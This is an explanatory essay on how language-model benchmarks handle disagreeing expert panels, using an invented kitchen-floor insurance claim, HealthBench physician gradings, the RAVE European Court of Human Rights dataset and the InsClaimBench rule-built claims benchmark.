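# Measuring Language Models Against Expert Panels That Disagree

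## Judgement tasks, expert panels and reference standards

Researchers test language models, the AI systems that read and write text, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers. Scoring is easy when each question has one right answer, as in arithmetic. But much professional work consists of judgement tasks, on which competent professionals can reach different answers from the same facts. Claims handlers, doctors and lawyers, for example, often reach different conclusions from colleagues who read the same file. To test a model on a judgement task, benchmark makers usually ask a group of professionals, called an expert panel, to answer or rate the same items, and then compare the model with the panel. If the panel disagrees, someone has to decide what the model's answer should match, and the meaning of the scores depends on that decision.

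### Ten handlers and one floor

In an invented insurance claim, a pipe under a kitchen floor has leaked slowly for several months and the boards have rotted. The homeowner's policy covers water that escapes from pipes but excludes damage that happens gradually. The file contains the policy, some photographs, the homeowner's account (the first sign was a soft patch by the sink) and a plumber's report, which dates the leak and mentions damp in the outside wall. Ten claims handlers read the file separately. Six would pay in full, three would pay in part and one would refuse.

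Each of these answers has some support. According to *Gradual damage*, a guidance page from the Financial Ombudsman Service, the British body that settles customers' complaints against financial firms, an insurer has a contractual right to decline a claim of this kind if the policy excludes gradual damage. This supports the handler who refuses. But the ombudsman also considers what is fair and reasonable, and is likely to tell the insurer to pay if the customer could not reasonably have known about the damage, which supports the six who would pay in full.

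Part payment also has precedents. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5738485*, a decision about a damp ground floor, the ombudsman did not let the insurer rely on the gradual-damage exclusion, but doubted that the leak had caused all of the damage. A policy limit can also lead to part payment. Edmunds, in *Man can't claim full insurance after fall through bathroom floor*, reported on a New Zealand homeowner whose insurer paid only up to the policy's limit for gradual damage, which most policies there set between $2,000 and $5,000.

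The ten handlers are the expert panel for this claim. The panel split is the share of the panel that chose each answer, here 60%, 30% and 10%. The modal answer is the one that most members chose, here "pay in full". The reference standard is whatever the makers of a benchmark score against, which could be the panel's vote, a guideline, a later outcome or a court's ruling. The answer key is the reference standard as applied to one item. If the standard is the panel's vote, the key for the floor claim could be the single label "pay in full" or a set of partial credits that also includes "pay in part".

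Medical researchers used panels of this kind long before language models existed. Evaluating a diagnostic test requires knowing which patients have the disease, but most conditions have no error-free test. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies that relied instead on a "panel diagnosis", in which two or more experts diagnose each patient from all the available information.

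Such panels also disagree, and the usual remedy is adjudication, which means settling the differences by discussion or by a further expert's decision. Bertens and colleagues found both procedures, as well as majority votes, though most of the 81 studies did not report how they had handled disagreements. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* describes similar methods for AI products that analyse images of the eye. Some graders talked until they agreed, some voted, and some passed the image to a senior clinician. Some of the datasets had only one grader, so no disagreement could appear.

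Adjudication can change the answer key. Suppose a senior handler takes over the floor claim and decides on part payment. The key becomes "pay in part", and a model that sides with six of the ten handlers is marked wrong. If the handlers discuss the claim instead, all ten might end up in favour of full payment. That would look like certainty, but it might reflect little more than the majority's persistence. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study in which mental-health experts rated AI responses, calls this danger "false consensus". The study traced at least some of the experts' differences to professional stance rather than confusion about the instructions, so further discussion would have hidden a real difference of opinion.

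### What a single stored answer loses

Most evaluations, as *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, assume that each test question has one correct or preferred answer. The scoring rule is then very short. If *a* is the model's answer and *k* the answer key, the score is 1 when *a* = *k* and 0 otherwise. With "pay in full" as the key, the floor claim gives these scores:

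| Model's answer | Handlers who gave it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 6 | 1 |
| Pay in part | 3 | 0 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 |
| "Repaint the car" | 0 | 0 |

A model that recommends part payment, as three experienced handlers did, gets the same score as a model that answers nonsense. The rule also hides how much the handlers disagreed about each claim. If all ten had agreed to pay in full, the stored key would have been the same, so nobody looking at the benchmark afterwards could tell the obvious claim from the contested one.

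The rule also limits the experts' own scores. Scoring the ten handlers against their modal answer gives an average of (6 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 0.6, so the panel would average 60% on a benchmark made up entirely of claims with this split. A model could score 95% on that benchmark just by being better at predicting the majority answer, without being a better claims handler than anyone on the panel. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* gives a general probabilistic argument that experts can almost never reach high scores unless the reference answers are nearly certain, and that where certainty is low, an expert may do no better than someone who labels at random.

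Once the makers of a dataset discard the split, later users cannot recover it. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), which argues that people construct every reference standard rather than simply find it, gives the example of a widely used mushroom dataset. Its labels came from a field guide, and its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class. That is sensible for people picking mushrooms to eat, but the dataset does not record which mushrooms were unknown, and researchers have treated "edible" and "poisonous" as the truth ever since.

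Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes the same loss in the diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Pathologists count plasma cells in a bone marrow sample, and the diagnosis requires abnormal plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the sample. Plasma cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal, so experienced specialists classify borderline cells differently. A majority vote gives each of those cells a definite label that doesn't show the cell was borderline.

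A single label is useful because the insurer has to send the homeowner one decision, and a score of 0 or 1 is easy to explain. Still, a benchmark that keeps the ten individual answers can report the modal answer when needed without losing the split.

### Agreement, rule-correctness and outcome

People who study professional judgement disagree about whether the three handlers who would pay in part have made a mistake. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Olivier Sibony, Sibony defines noise as unwanted variability in professional judgements. His example is two doctors who give the same patient different diagnoses, so at least one of them must be wrong. Gitau holds that when two specialists disagree about a borderline plasma cell, neither is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions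 of a shared standard that nobody has fully written down.

The two views are less far apart than they look. Sibony has in mind a fact about the patient that exists whatever the doctors think. Gitau has in mind a category with a fuzzy edge. Most professional work contains some of each, which is one reason why the word "accuracy" causes so much trouble in this field. People use it for three different things:

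- agreement with a panel, where the model gives the answer that the experts gave;
- rule-correctness, where the model gives the answer that follows from a written rule or guideline;
- being proved right by events, where the model gives the answer that later facts bear out.

These can differ completely in the floor claim. Suppose the builders eventually lift the boards and find that half of the rot came from damp in the wall, not the pipe.

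| Reference standard | Answer that counts as accurate |
|---|---|
| Vote of the ten handlers | Pay in full |
| Gradual-damage exclusion, read literally | Refuse |
| What the builders find under the floor | Pay in part |

Three models could each claim perfect accuracy on this item and never give the same answer.

A rule gives a firm standard only after someone has chosen which rule to apply. The exclusion alone supports refusal, but if the ombudsman's test of what the customer could have known is added, the same facts may support payment. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark of car, property and health insurance claims, builds its answer key from rules. Claims experts, with help from language models, broke policy terms and insurance law into small propositions that are true or false on the evidence. A language model then wrote claim files in which the evidence settles each proposition. Fixed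 formulas combine the true and false values into a decision and an amount, so the answer is known by construction. But the files are tidier than real ones, in which, as the paper acknowledges, evidence may be missing or contradictory. Handlers tend to disagree over files with those problems.

A model can agree with experts far more often than it is correct. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth on dental images. One commercial platform detected 92.3% of the diseased teeth when the standard was a consensus of people reading the same images, but 47.9% when the standard was separate three-dimensional scans. The most likely reason for much of the difference is that ordinary radiographs do not show many of the lesions, so human readers miss them, as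 does a model that reproduces the readers' labels. The scans are also a proxy, because confirming the disease requires examining tissue under a microscope.

In law, outcomes are often not the best standard. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak one can win because the law clearly favours its side. A benchmark that rewarded the winning brief would partly measure which case the lawyer happened to get. Outcomes also settle only some of what a professional has to decide. Builders who open up a water-damaged floor can establish where the water came from, but not whether the homeowner should have noticed the soft patch sooner.

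### Claim files, clinical vignettes and legal work

Insurance, medicine and law supply most of the examples in this field, and their materials differ considerably. An insurance claim file combines a policy with evidence about a loss. The handler has to work out whether the policy was in force and the claimant entitled to claim, what happened and what caused it, whether the policy covers or excludes that cause, and how much is due. Benchmarks often simplify this task. The insurance task in *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests, pairs a few lines of policy with a few lines of claim. One policy, for instance, covers identity theft unless it is connected with the policyholder's business. The model must answer that the policy clearly covers the claim, that it clearly does not, or that the matter is unclear. *LegalBench* treated disagreement among the people who read a pair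 as a sign of ambiguous wording, so "unclear" can be the correct answer when readers disagreed.

A clinical vignette is a short written description of a patient, typically with age, symptoms, history and test results, followed by a question about the diagnosis or the next step. Other medical benchmarks use conversations. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians read a conversation and a model's response and mark whether the response meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 such cases.

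That share probably understates the disagreement, because a typical case had only two physicians. In the floor claim, for example, the ten handlers form 45 possible pairs. Both handlers would pay in full in 15 pairs and in part in three, so a pair drawn at random agrees with probability 18/45, or 40%. A benchmark using only two of these handlers would therefore have had a 40% chance of recording this contested claim as unanimous. The rate at which two experts agree on the same items is called expert-expert agreement.

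Legal tasks range from short questions about a statute or a case to long pieces of drafting. Yang and colleagues used tasks such as answering the arguments in an opponent's brief, preparing questions for jurors and rewriting a clause in a warrant agreement to favour the client. Such tasks have no modal answer, since no two lawyers will write the same clause. Experts can instead score a draft against a rubric, a list of usually weighted criteria, or pick the better of two drafts in a pairwise comparison, though their judgements may differ with either method. In *LegalBench2*, Guha describes the quality of legal work as continuous, because drafts are better or worse rather than right or wrong, and as contested, because experts may reasonably prefer different drafts.

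### What a match rate can support

These distinctions matter in practice to anyone who buys or licenses a model. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues observe that little public information exists on how well commercial legal AI tools perform, and that no measure of a good contract is universally accepted. A law firm could therefore get different results from two careful tests of the same tool simply because the testers disagreed about what makes a contract good.

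Regulators in Utah already consider how often a medical AI system agrees with physicians. The state has let the company Doctronic run a pilot in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the system's treatment plans had matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases compared by the company, and that this analysis helped inform the state's decision to proceed. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot, but officials declined. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) invited the board to review the pilot's data with officials, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates" and at how often the system hands a case to a doctor. During the first phase, a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the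 system proves safe, physicians will review renewals only after the prescription has gone out, and later only a random sample.

A concordance rate measures agreement with a panel, which sometimes has only one member. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. The sample was small, and the physicians were Doctronic's own. Unlike the ten handlers, who read their file separately, the physicians were checking recommendations the system had already made, and people who check a machine's output tend to go along with it.

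The other 9% might be differences of style or dangerous errors, and the rate doesn't distinguish between them. Utah's regulators have some protection against this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the company also rates its disagreements with clinicians by medical risk, and after about three months it had reported none above "minor-to-moderate".

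## How much experts disagree and why

Experts disagree for several reasons, and only some are faults. Two claims handlers may differ because one is more generous, the file is missing a date, one of them was tired, or they have different ideas of what is fair. A benchmark maker who treats these reasons alike will either throw away real differences of opinion or keep errors in the answer key.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

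The usual vocabulary comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Their term for variation between professionals who ought to be interchangeable is system noise. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book, lists three types:

- level noise, where some experts are stricter or more generous than others on average;
- pattern noise, where experts react differently to particular cases, as when one handler is suspicious of thefts and another of water damage;
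- occasion noise, where the same expert judges the same case differently on different days.

Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, treat occasion noise as a part of pattern noise, next to "stable" pattern noise, which recurs whenever the expert meets that kind of case. A small example shows why the two are hard to separate. Three handlers each set a payout for the same three claims, in thousands of pounds:

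| Handler | Kitchen floor | Storm-damaged roof | Stolen jewellery | Handler's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Claim's average | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Handler A averages 1 below the overall mean of 6 and handler C averages 1 above it. That is level noise, and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 2/3. If the handlers differed only in generosity, A would have offered 5 for the roof, which is the claim's average of 6 less A's usual 1. A offered 4, so there is a leftover of −1. Six of the nine payouts have a leftover of 1 in one direction or the other and three have none, which gives pattern noise a variance of 6/9, or 2/3. The two parts add up to the whole variance between handlers judging the same claim:

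system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², or 4/3 = 2/3 + 2/3.

Suppose A rereads the roof file a month later and offers 5. The leftover is now gone, so it was occasion noise rather than a consistent way of judging roof claims. Nobody could have known that from the table, because each handler had judged each claim only once.

### The insurance noise audit

An organisation can measure noise by having many people judge the same case independently and comparing their answers. Kahneman and his colleagues call this a noise audit. The best-known one took place at an unnamed insurance company. Kahneman told Freakonomics that several dozen underwriters, who decide what to charge for cover, each set a premium for the same prepared cases. In the same audit, claims adjusters put a value on identical claims.

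Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) reproduces an interview in which Kahneman explains the measure. It takes two people at random and divides the difference between their figures by the average of the two:

relative difference = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / ((*x*₁ + *x*₂) / 2)

If one adjuster values the floor claim at £6,280 and another at £9,720, the difference is £3,440, or 43% of their £8,000 average. According to strategy+business, the median difference, measured this way, was 43% for the company's claims adjusters and 55% for its underwriters. When 828 senior executives from various industries were asked how much variation they would expect in expert judgements, their median answer was 10%.

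The exact figures, though well known, vary between sources. In the interview that Conversable Economist reproduces, Kahneman put the result for claims at about 58%, not 43%. The book quotes a senior executive who put the yearly cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars, while Kahneman spoke of billions in Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*. In every version, the variation was several times what executives expected, and similar audits elsewhere found gaps of about the same size. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that analysts at an investment firm differed by 44% on average when they valued one company from the same accounts. Kahneman also described a study in which 208 federal judges sentenced the defendants in 16 fictitious cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges typically differed by more than three years.

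These percentages measure differences in amounts. Two adjusters can be 43% apart on a payout and still agree that the policy covers the loss, so the insurance figure can't be compared with a rate of disagreement on yes-or-no questions. A difference between two people also combines all three types of noise. Separating them requires many experts to judge many cases, and medicine has supplied a large set of such judgements.

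### Sixty thousand gradings

HealthBench is OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations. Its rubrics add or subtract up to ten points for each criterion a response meets. OpenAI also published a set of gradings in which physicians marked criteria "met" or "not met", so that others could compare automated graders with the physicians. The set covers 34 criteria, all of which physicians had agreed on beforehand.

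Borgohain and Mariathas analysed all 60,896 gradings, in which 186 physicians judged 29,511 cases. A case is one response judged on one criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall. Across the benchmark's seven themes, the disagreement rate ranged from 19.2% for responses that should express uncertainty to 30.0% for those that should ask the user for more information.

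To find where the variation comes from, the study codes "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fits this model:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

Physicians who say "met" more often than others get a positive leniency, and criteria that responses usually satisfy get a positive easiness. Whatever these two terms cannot predict goes into the remainder. The variance of each term, divided by the total, is its share:

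| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Level noise, shown in the first row, is small. The square root of 0.0043 is about 0.07, so a fairly strict physician marks a criterion as met about 69% of the time, compared with 76% for the average physician. Seven physicians stood out as unusual graders, but leaving out their verdicts lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

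Strictness matters much more in some other tasks. For *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists independently examined the same 792 suspicious skin lesions. One of them diagnosed non-invasive melanoma, the earliest stage of this skin cancer, in 4.7% of the lesions, and another in 18.6%. All eight agreed on only 53.5% of the lesions. On 72 lesions no diagnosis had a majority, so the most experienced pathologist decided. That pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others, and non-invasive melanoma least often. The answer key for those 72 lesions therefore includes one person's level noise, and 37 of them are labelled invasive melanoma.

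The 81.8% remainder in HealthBench can include real differences between responses as well as noise. Borgohain and Mariathas equate it with pattern noise and occasion noise together, but their model has no term for the case itself. If physicians agree that one response plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, the difference between the two responses still ends up in the remainder.

The published figures allow a rough correction. For verdicts of 0 and 1, the variance between physicians judging the same case is half the probability that two of them disagree. That probability is 22.5%, so the variance from disagreement is about 0.11, or about 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 60% for pattern and occasion noise. The other 22 points or so of the remainder are differences between cases that the physicians saw in the same way. Pattern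 and occasion noise are still by far the largest part of the disagreement, but they make up about three-fifths of all variation rather than four-fifths.

In the same study, the choice of criterion accounts for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in physicians' disagreement, so rewriting a few bad criteria would not remove much of it. Medical specialty hardly matters either, as none of the 300 possible pairs of specialties differed reliably. Disputed cases are also hard for software to identify from their text. A predictor that used simple features such as length ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, and predictors that used a numerical summary of the text's meaning did no better than chance.

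The quality of the response predicts disagreement better. Physicians agree about responses that are clearly good or clearly bad and disagree about borderline ones. Some of this pattern follows from the way the study measures quality, as the share of physicians who passed the response, because a share near one half requires disagreement. When the researchers left each case out of its own quality score, a much weaker effect remained, explaining about 3% of the variance.

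### Missing facts and medical ambiguity

The study's most useful finding concerns reducible and irreducible uncertainty, which people often confuse. Uncertainty is reducible when someone could supply the missing information. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot what to do about their child's fever without giving the child's age, which a doctor would need to know. Uncertainty is irreducible when the conversation includes all the relevant facts but medicine has no settled answer.

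Physicians had sorted some of the HealthBench conversations into these categories in a separate exercise, so the tags did not come from the gradings under study. For the 8,526 cases with tags, Borgohain and Mariathas found these rates:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
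| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of disagreement are 0.280 / 0.720 = 0.389 with reducible uncertainty and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.152 with none, a ratio of about 2.55. Physicians also disagreed more often on conversations tagged as lacking enough context, at 35.3% of cases compared with 25.8% of the others.

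The physicians were judging whether a response met a criterion, not answering the medical questions themselves. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response should have called the evidence unsettled, so this result doesn't prove that doctors agree about hard medical questions. The uncertainty range around the figure of 1.01 also runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect of medical ambiguity remains possible.

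The finding about missing facts has limits too. The study compares different conversations, not the same conversation with and without the missing fact. Vague conversations may attract disagreement for another reason. For instance, physicians may be grading whether the response asked the right follow-up question, which is a matter of taste as well as medicine. An experiment that added the child's age to half the copies of a conversation would test this. Although the odds of disagreement more than double when facts are missing, the tags explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. Physicians still agree about many of these conversations, and they also disagree about many that are missing nothing.

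Two features of the data limit the whole analysis. First, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so a dispute is nearly always one against one, and there is no way to tell whether one grader's verdict was unusual or the profession is evenly divided. Second, no physician graded the same case twice, so occasion noise cannot be separated from stable pattern noise, as in the example of handler A and the roof. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this and list a test of physicians' self-consistency as the first study still to do.

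### The same expert on another day

Breast pathology has such a test, and Borgohain and Mariathas cite it. Forty-nine pathologists from eight American states each read 60 biopsy slides, one per case, and read them again at least nine months later. Agreement depended heavily on the diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists, first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
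| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

When pathologists reread slides they had diagnosed as atypia nine months earlier, they repeated the diagnosis only about half the time. Two different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time, which is only ten points lower. Most of the apparent disagreement between pathologists over atypia would therefore remain even if a single pathologist read every slide twice.

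Surgeons show a similar inconsistency. Dlugos and colleagues describe an older survey in which surgeons gave their opinion on 19 test cases on two occasions. In 12 of the 19, at least a fifth of the responses changed. But in eight of nine straightforward control cases, more than 95% of the surgeons agreed with one another.

The size of a reversal matters as well as its frequency. Fingerprint examiners also change their answers when they see the same prints again, but Kahneman told Hidden Brain that they move between being sure and being unsure, not from a definite match to a definite non-match. A benchmark that allows only two answers would record some of these shifts as complete changes of mind.

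Based on the atypia figure, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might account for 20% to 40% of their remainder. This is a guess, because atypia is the hardest of the four diagnoses and looking at a slide differs from checking a chatbot's reply against a sentence. The pathology result does show that an expert's single answer to a borderline case is weak evidence of their considered view.

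### Two lawyers at the European Court of Human Rights

Researchers have measured legal disagreement less, but one study looked closely at its causes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, built a dataset called RAVE from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Two experts in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases. For each convention article the applicant had invoked, they predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the words in the facts that supported their prediction. The 40 cases produced 76 case-article pairs.

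The researchers compared the highlighting word by word using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa averaged 0.24 across the 76 pairs and was never higher than 0.56. One lawyer highlighted an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373, so part of the gap was level noise, here a difference in how much text each lawyer marked.

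With the two lawyers' help, Xu and colleagues then listed the causes of disagreement. Some lie in the material and some in the annotators, the people who label the data. For several causes, the researchers found a measurable proxy and checked whether agreement was lower where it was present.

| Cause | How it arises in these cases | Stand-in | Average kappa with it, and without |
|---|---|---|---|
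| Genuine ambiguity | The convention's abstract wording allows several readings | The judges' vote was split | 0.34, 0.22 |
| | | The court lists it as a key case | 0.25, 0.24 |
| Unclear narrative | Court staff write long or repetitive summaries of the facts | Number of paragraphs | Agreement falls as the number rises |
| Missing context | The lawyers do not know exactly what the applicant alleged | The court's database omits the allegation | 0.09, 0.28 |
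| | | The allegation concerns Article 6 | 0.15, 0.26 |
| Annotator's error | Careless marking or awkward software | None | |
| Subjectivity | Training, opinions and experience differ | Only one lawyer knew the case | 0.26, 0.24 |
| Change over time | An annotator's habits shift, or the case law does | None | |

Missing context had the clearest effect. The lawyers knew only that the applicant had invoked Article 6, the right to a fair trial, and not which of its many parts. They also wanted to know which complaint was the main one. The court's public database was of limited help because it omitted some allegations in about a quarter of the 50 cases the team sampled.

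Genuine ambiguity had no such effect, and the two lawyers agreed more on cases that had divided the judges. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law had settled by the time the lawyers read those cases, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the result. They also report that the lawyers' highlighting matched better when their predictions of the outcome differed. This finding is hard to use because the paper defines that variable in one place as the lawyers making the same prediction and in another as making different predictions.

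As in HealthBench, missing information is associated with more disagreement, while the available signs of real ambiguity are not. Two studies in different fields give each other some support, but not much. RAVE has only two lawyers, several of its pairs come from the same case, and neither lawyer repeated the task, so occasion noise again can't be measured. A split vote among judges is also a poor sign of ambiguity about which facts matter, because judges can agree on the relevant facts and still disagree about whether they amount to a violation.

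### Supplying facts, averaging and keeping the split

When missing information causes disagreement, the remedy is to supply it before asking for a judgement. A claim file might need the date the homeowner first noticed the soft patch, and RAVE would have needed the exact part of Article 6 to be named. Instructions can also have gaps. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) describes how four legal experts prepared to judge explanations of the same court's decisions. They labelled three decisions separately, met to discuss their differences, rewrote the guidelines and repeated the process with new decisions until they had covered twelve. They spent much of that work deciding what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion.

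Such checks can also reveal errors in the answer key. In one widely used dataset of the court's cases, Namazov and colleagues found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" were labelled correctly. In most of the others, the court had declared the complaint inadmissible without deciding whether there was a violation, so a lawyer who disagreed with the label would have been right.

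Averaging experts' judgements reduces noise. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average of *n* judgements (its typical distance from the true mean) is that of a single judgement divided by √*n*. In an interview in Conversable Economist, Kahneman gave the example of Google, which has at least four people assess each job candidate independently. Averaging four assessments halves the noise, because √4 = 2. Kahneman also said that having twelve underwriters assess the same risk would eliminate the noise, but by the formula it would remove about 71%. Averaging would not reduce any bias that all twelve share.

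This works only if the errors are independent. Sibony warns in McKinsey Quarterly that if the boss speaks first, the others drift towards the boss's answer, which hides the noise without necessarily improving the judgement. Kahneman recommends that people write down their own answers before a case conference and use the meeting to compare them. For a benchmark, that means collecting every expert's answer before any discussion.

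Averaging is the wrong way to handle a real difference of view. If five handlers think an exclusion applies and would pay nothing, and five think it does not and would pay £10,000, the average is £5,000, which none of them would defend. Xu and colleagues agree with researchers who regard such variation as information about the task and want datasets to keep it.

A benchmark maker can roughly tell a view from noise by showing some cases to the same experts again and asking for their reasons. Suppose the three handlers who would pay for part of the floor see the file again after two months. If two of them now choose full payment, much of the 30% was occasion noise. If all three choose part payment again and point to the damp in the outside wall, the 30% reflects a view about causation and should stay in the answer key. The reasons matter because a consistent answer can still be a mistake that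 needs correcting, as when a handler refuses the claim twice after misreading the exclusion.

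## Benchmarks that keep only what experts agree on

Asking experts twice and recording their reasons is slow, and a single label is easier to score against than divided opinions. Many benchmark makers therefore remove disagreement before testing any model. Some write cases whose facts allow only one answer. Some ask experts to rate possible actions and put those of uncertain value in a separate class. Others score answers only on criteria that several experts have approved. Each method makes a model's mistakes easier to identify but leaves out some of what professionals argue about.

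### Claims built from rules

*InsClaimBench*, the insurance benchmark whose answer key comes from rules, contains 3,780 claims. The paper calls its true-or-false propositions atomic rules. One of them, for example, is that the event happened within the insurance period. Formulas combine the atomic rules into three intermediate decisions, called modules:

- contract and claim eligibility, which covers whether the policy and the claimant meet the conditions for a claim;
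- event and causation, which covers what happened and what caused the loss;
- coverage and exclusions, which covers whether the policy includes or excludes that kind of loss.

The insurer owes a payment only if all three modules come out true, and a further formula then gives the amount.

The paper works through a medical claim. The patient's treatment fell within the policy's waiting period, during which the insurer does not normally pay, but the policy makes an exception for accidents. In words, the formula for the second module is:

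event and causation = covered event AND necessary expenses AND (outside waiting period OR accident OR waiver)

The first two parts are true, and the accident makes the third part true, so the claim passes this module. An exclusion also fits the facts, but an exception to that exclusion applies, so the claim passes the third module too. The bill is 24,000 yuan. Subtracting 2,000 for items outside the cover and 10,000 that the patient has already recovered elsewhere leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest:

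payout = 0.5 × 10,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan

If only 6,500 yuan remained under the policy's limit, the payout would be 6,500.

The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the claim files by producing a short piece of evidence for each rule and joining the pieces into a complete claim. It also wrote variants of each claim, reversing a chosen rule by changing the facts behind it and leaving unrelated facts alone. The benchmark has 375 base claims and 3,405 variants. Because the formulas give a new answer for every variant, the makers know exactly what a changed fact should affect. With real claims, they would have to ask a panel again after each change.

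Four claims experts, working in two pairs, checked about 10% of the claims without seeing the answer key. They matched it on 94.0% of individual rules, 96.8% of payout decisions and 96.3% of amounts. The experts in one pair agreed with each other on 91.5% of judgements (kappa 0.82), and those in the other on 91.3% (kappa 0.81). Since the generator had written the evidence to settle each rule, most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from misreading or badly written evidence, not differences of professional opinion.

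In this check, experts mostly reach the intended answers from the generated files, but that is little evidence of how often handlers would agree on real claims. In the kitchen floor claim, for example, one rule might depend on whether the homeowner could reasonably have known about the leak. A generator could make the rule true by writing that the homeowner had been mopping up water by the sink every week since March, or false by writing that fitted cupboards hid the damage until the floor gave way. Experts would agree about both versions. In the file that divided the ten handlers, the only sign of the leak is a soft patch by the sink, and instructions to settle the rule would not lead a generator to write something so ambiguous.

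The experts also worked from a list of the rules that applied. Handlers with a real claim file may disagree about which rule matters. For example, one may read the gradual-damage exclusion literally while another asks what is fair to the customer. *InsClaimBench* settled such questions in its formulas.

### Six models and four experts

Small errors add up quickly in the results for the six models. All figures are percentages. The third column is calculated from the published figures, as explained below the table.

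| Model | Single rules right | All rules in a claim right, if errors were independent | All rules in a claim right | Payout decision right | Decision and amount right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 35 | 36.9 | 80.1 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.6 | 28 | 32.0 | 79.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 91.9 | 14 | 26.4 | 76.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.5 | 13 | 15.0 | 74.2 | 47.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3 | 7 | 14.7 | 80.2 | 64.3 |
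| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.1 | 4 | 26.5 | 77.5 | 69.2 |

The benchmark has 86,656 rule judgements across 3,780 claims, or about 23 per claim. If a model gets each rule right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it gets all 23 right with probability *p*²³. GPT-5.6 Sol judges 95.5% of rules correctly, so it should get every rule right in about 35% of claims (0.955²³), which is close to the actual 36.9%.

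DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got every rule right in 26.5% of claims, far more than the 4% expected if its errors were independent, so the errors must be concentrated in some claims. One cause is a property insurance rule that the model got wrong in 77% of the claims where it applied.

The paper reports that experts got 92.5% of whole claims right, compared with 36.9% for the models. But the experts were right on 94.0% of single rules, and if their errors were independent, only about 24% of claims would have no mistakes. For both expert figures to hold, all the wrong judgements, 6.0% of the total, would have to fall in the other 7.5% of claims. The experts would have got roughly 80% of the rules in those claims wrong, which is worse than chance. An expert might misread a whole file that way, but this is unlikely to explain so many errors. The 92.5% needs an explanation before it is compared with the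 models' figure.

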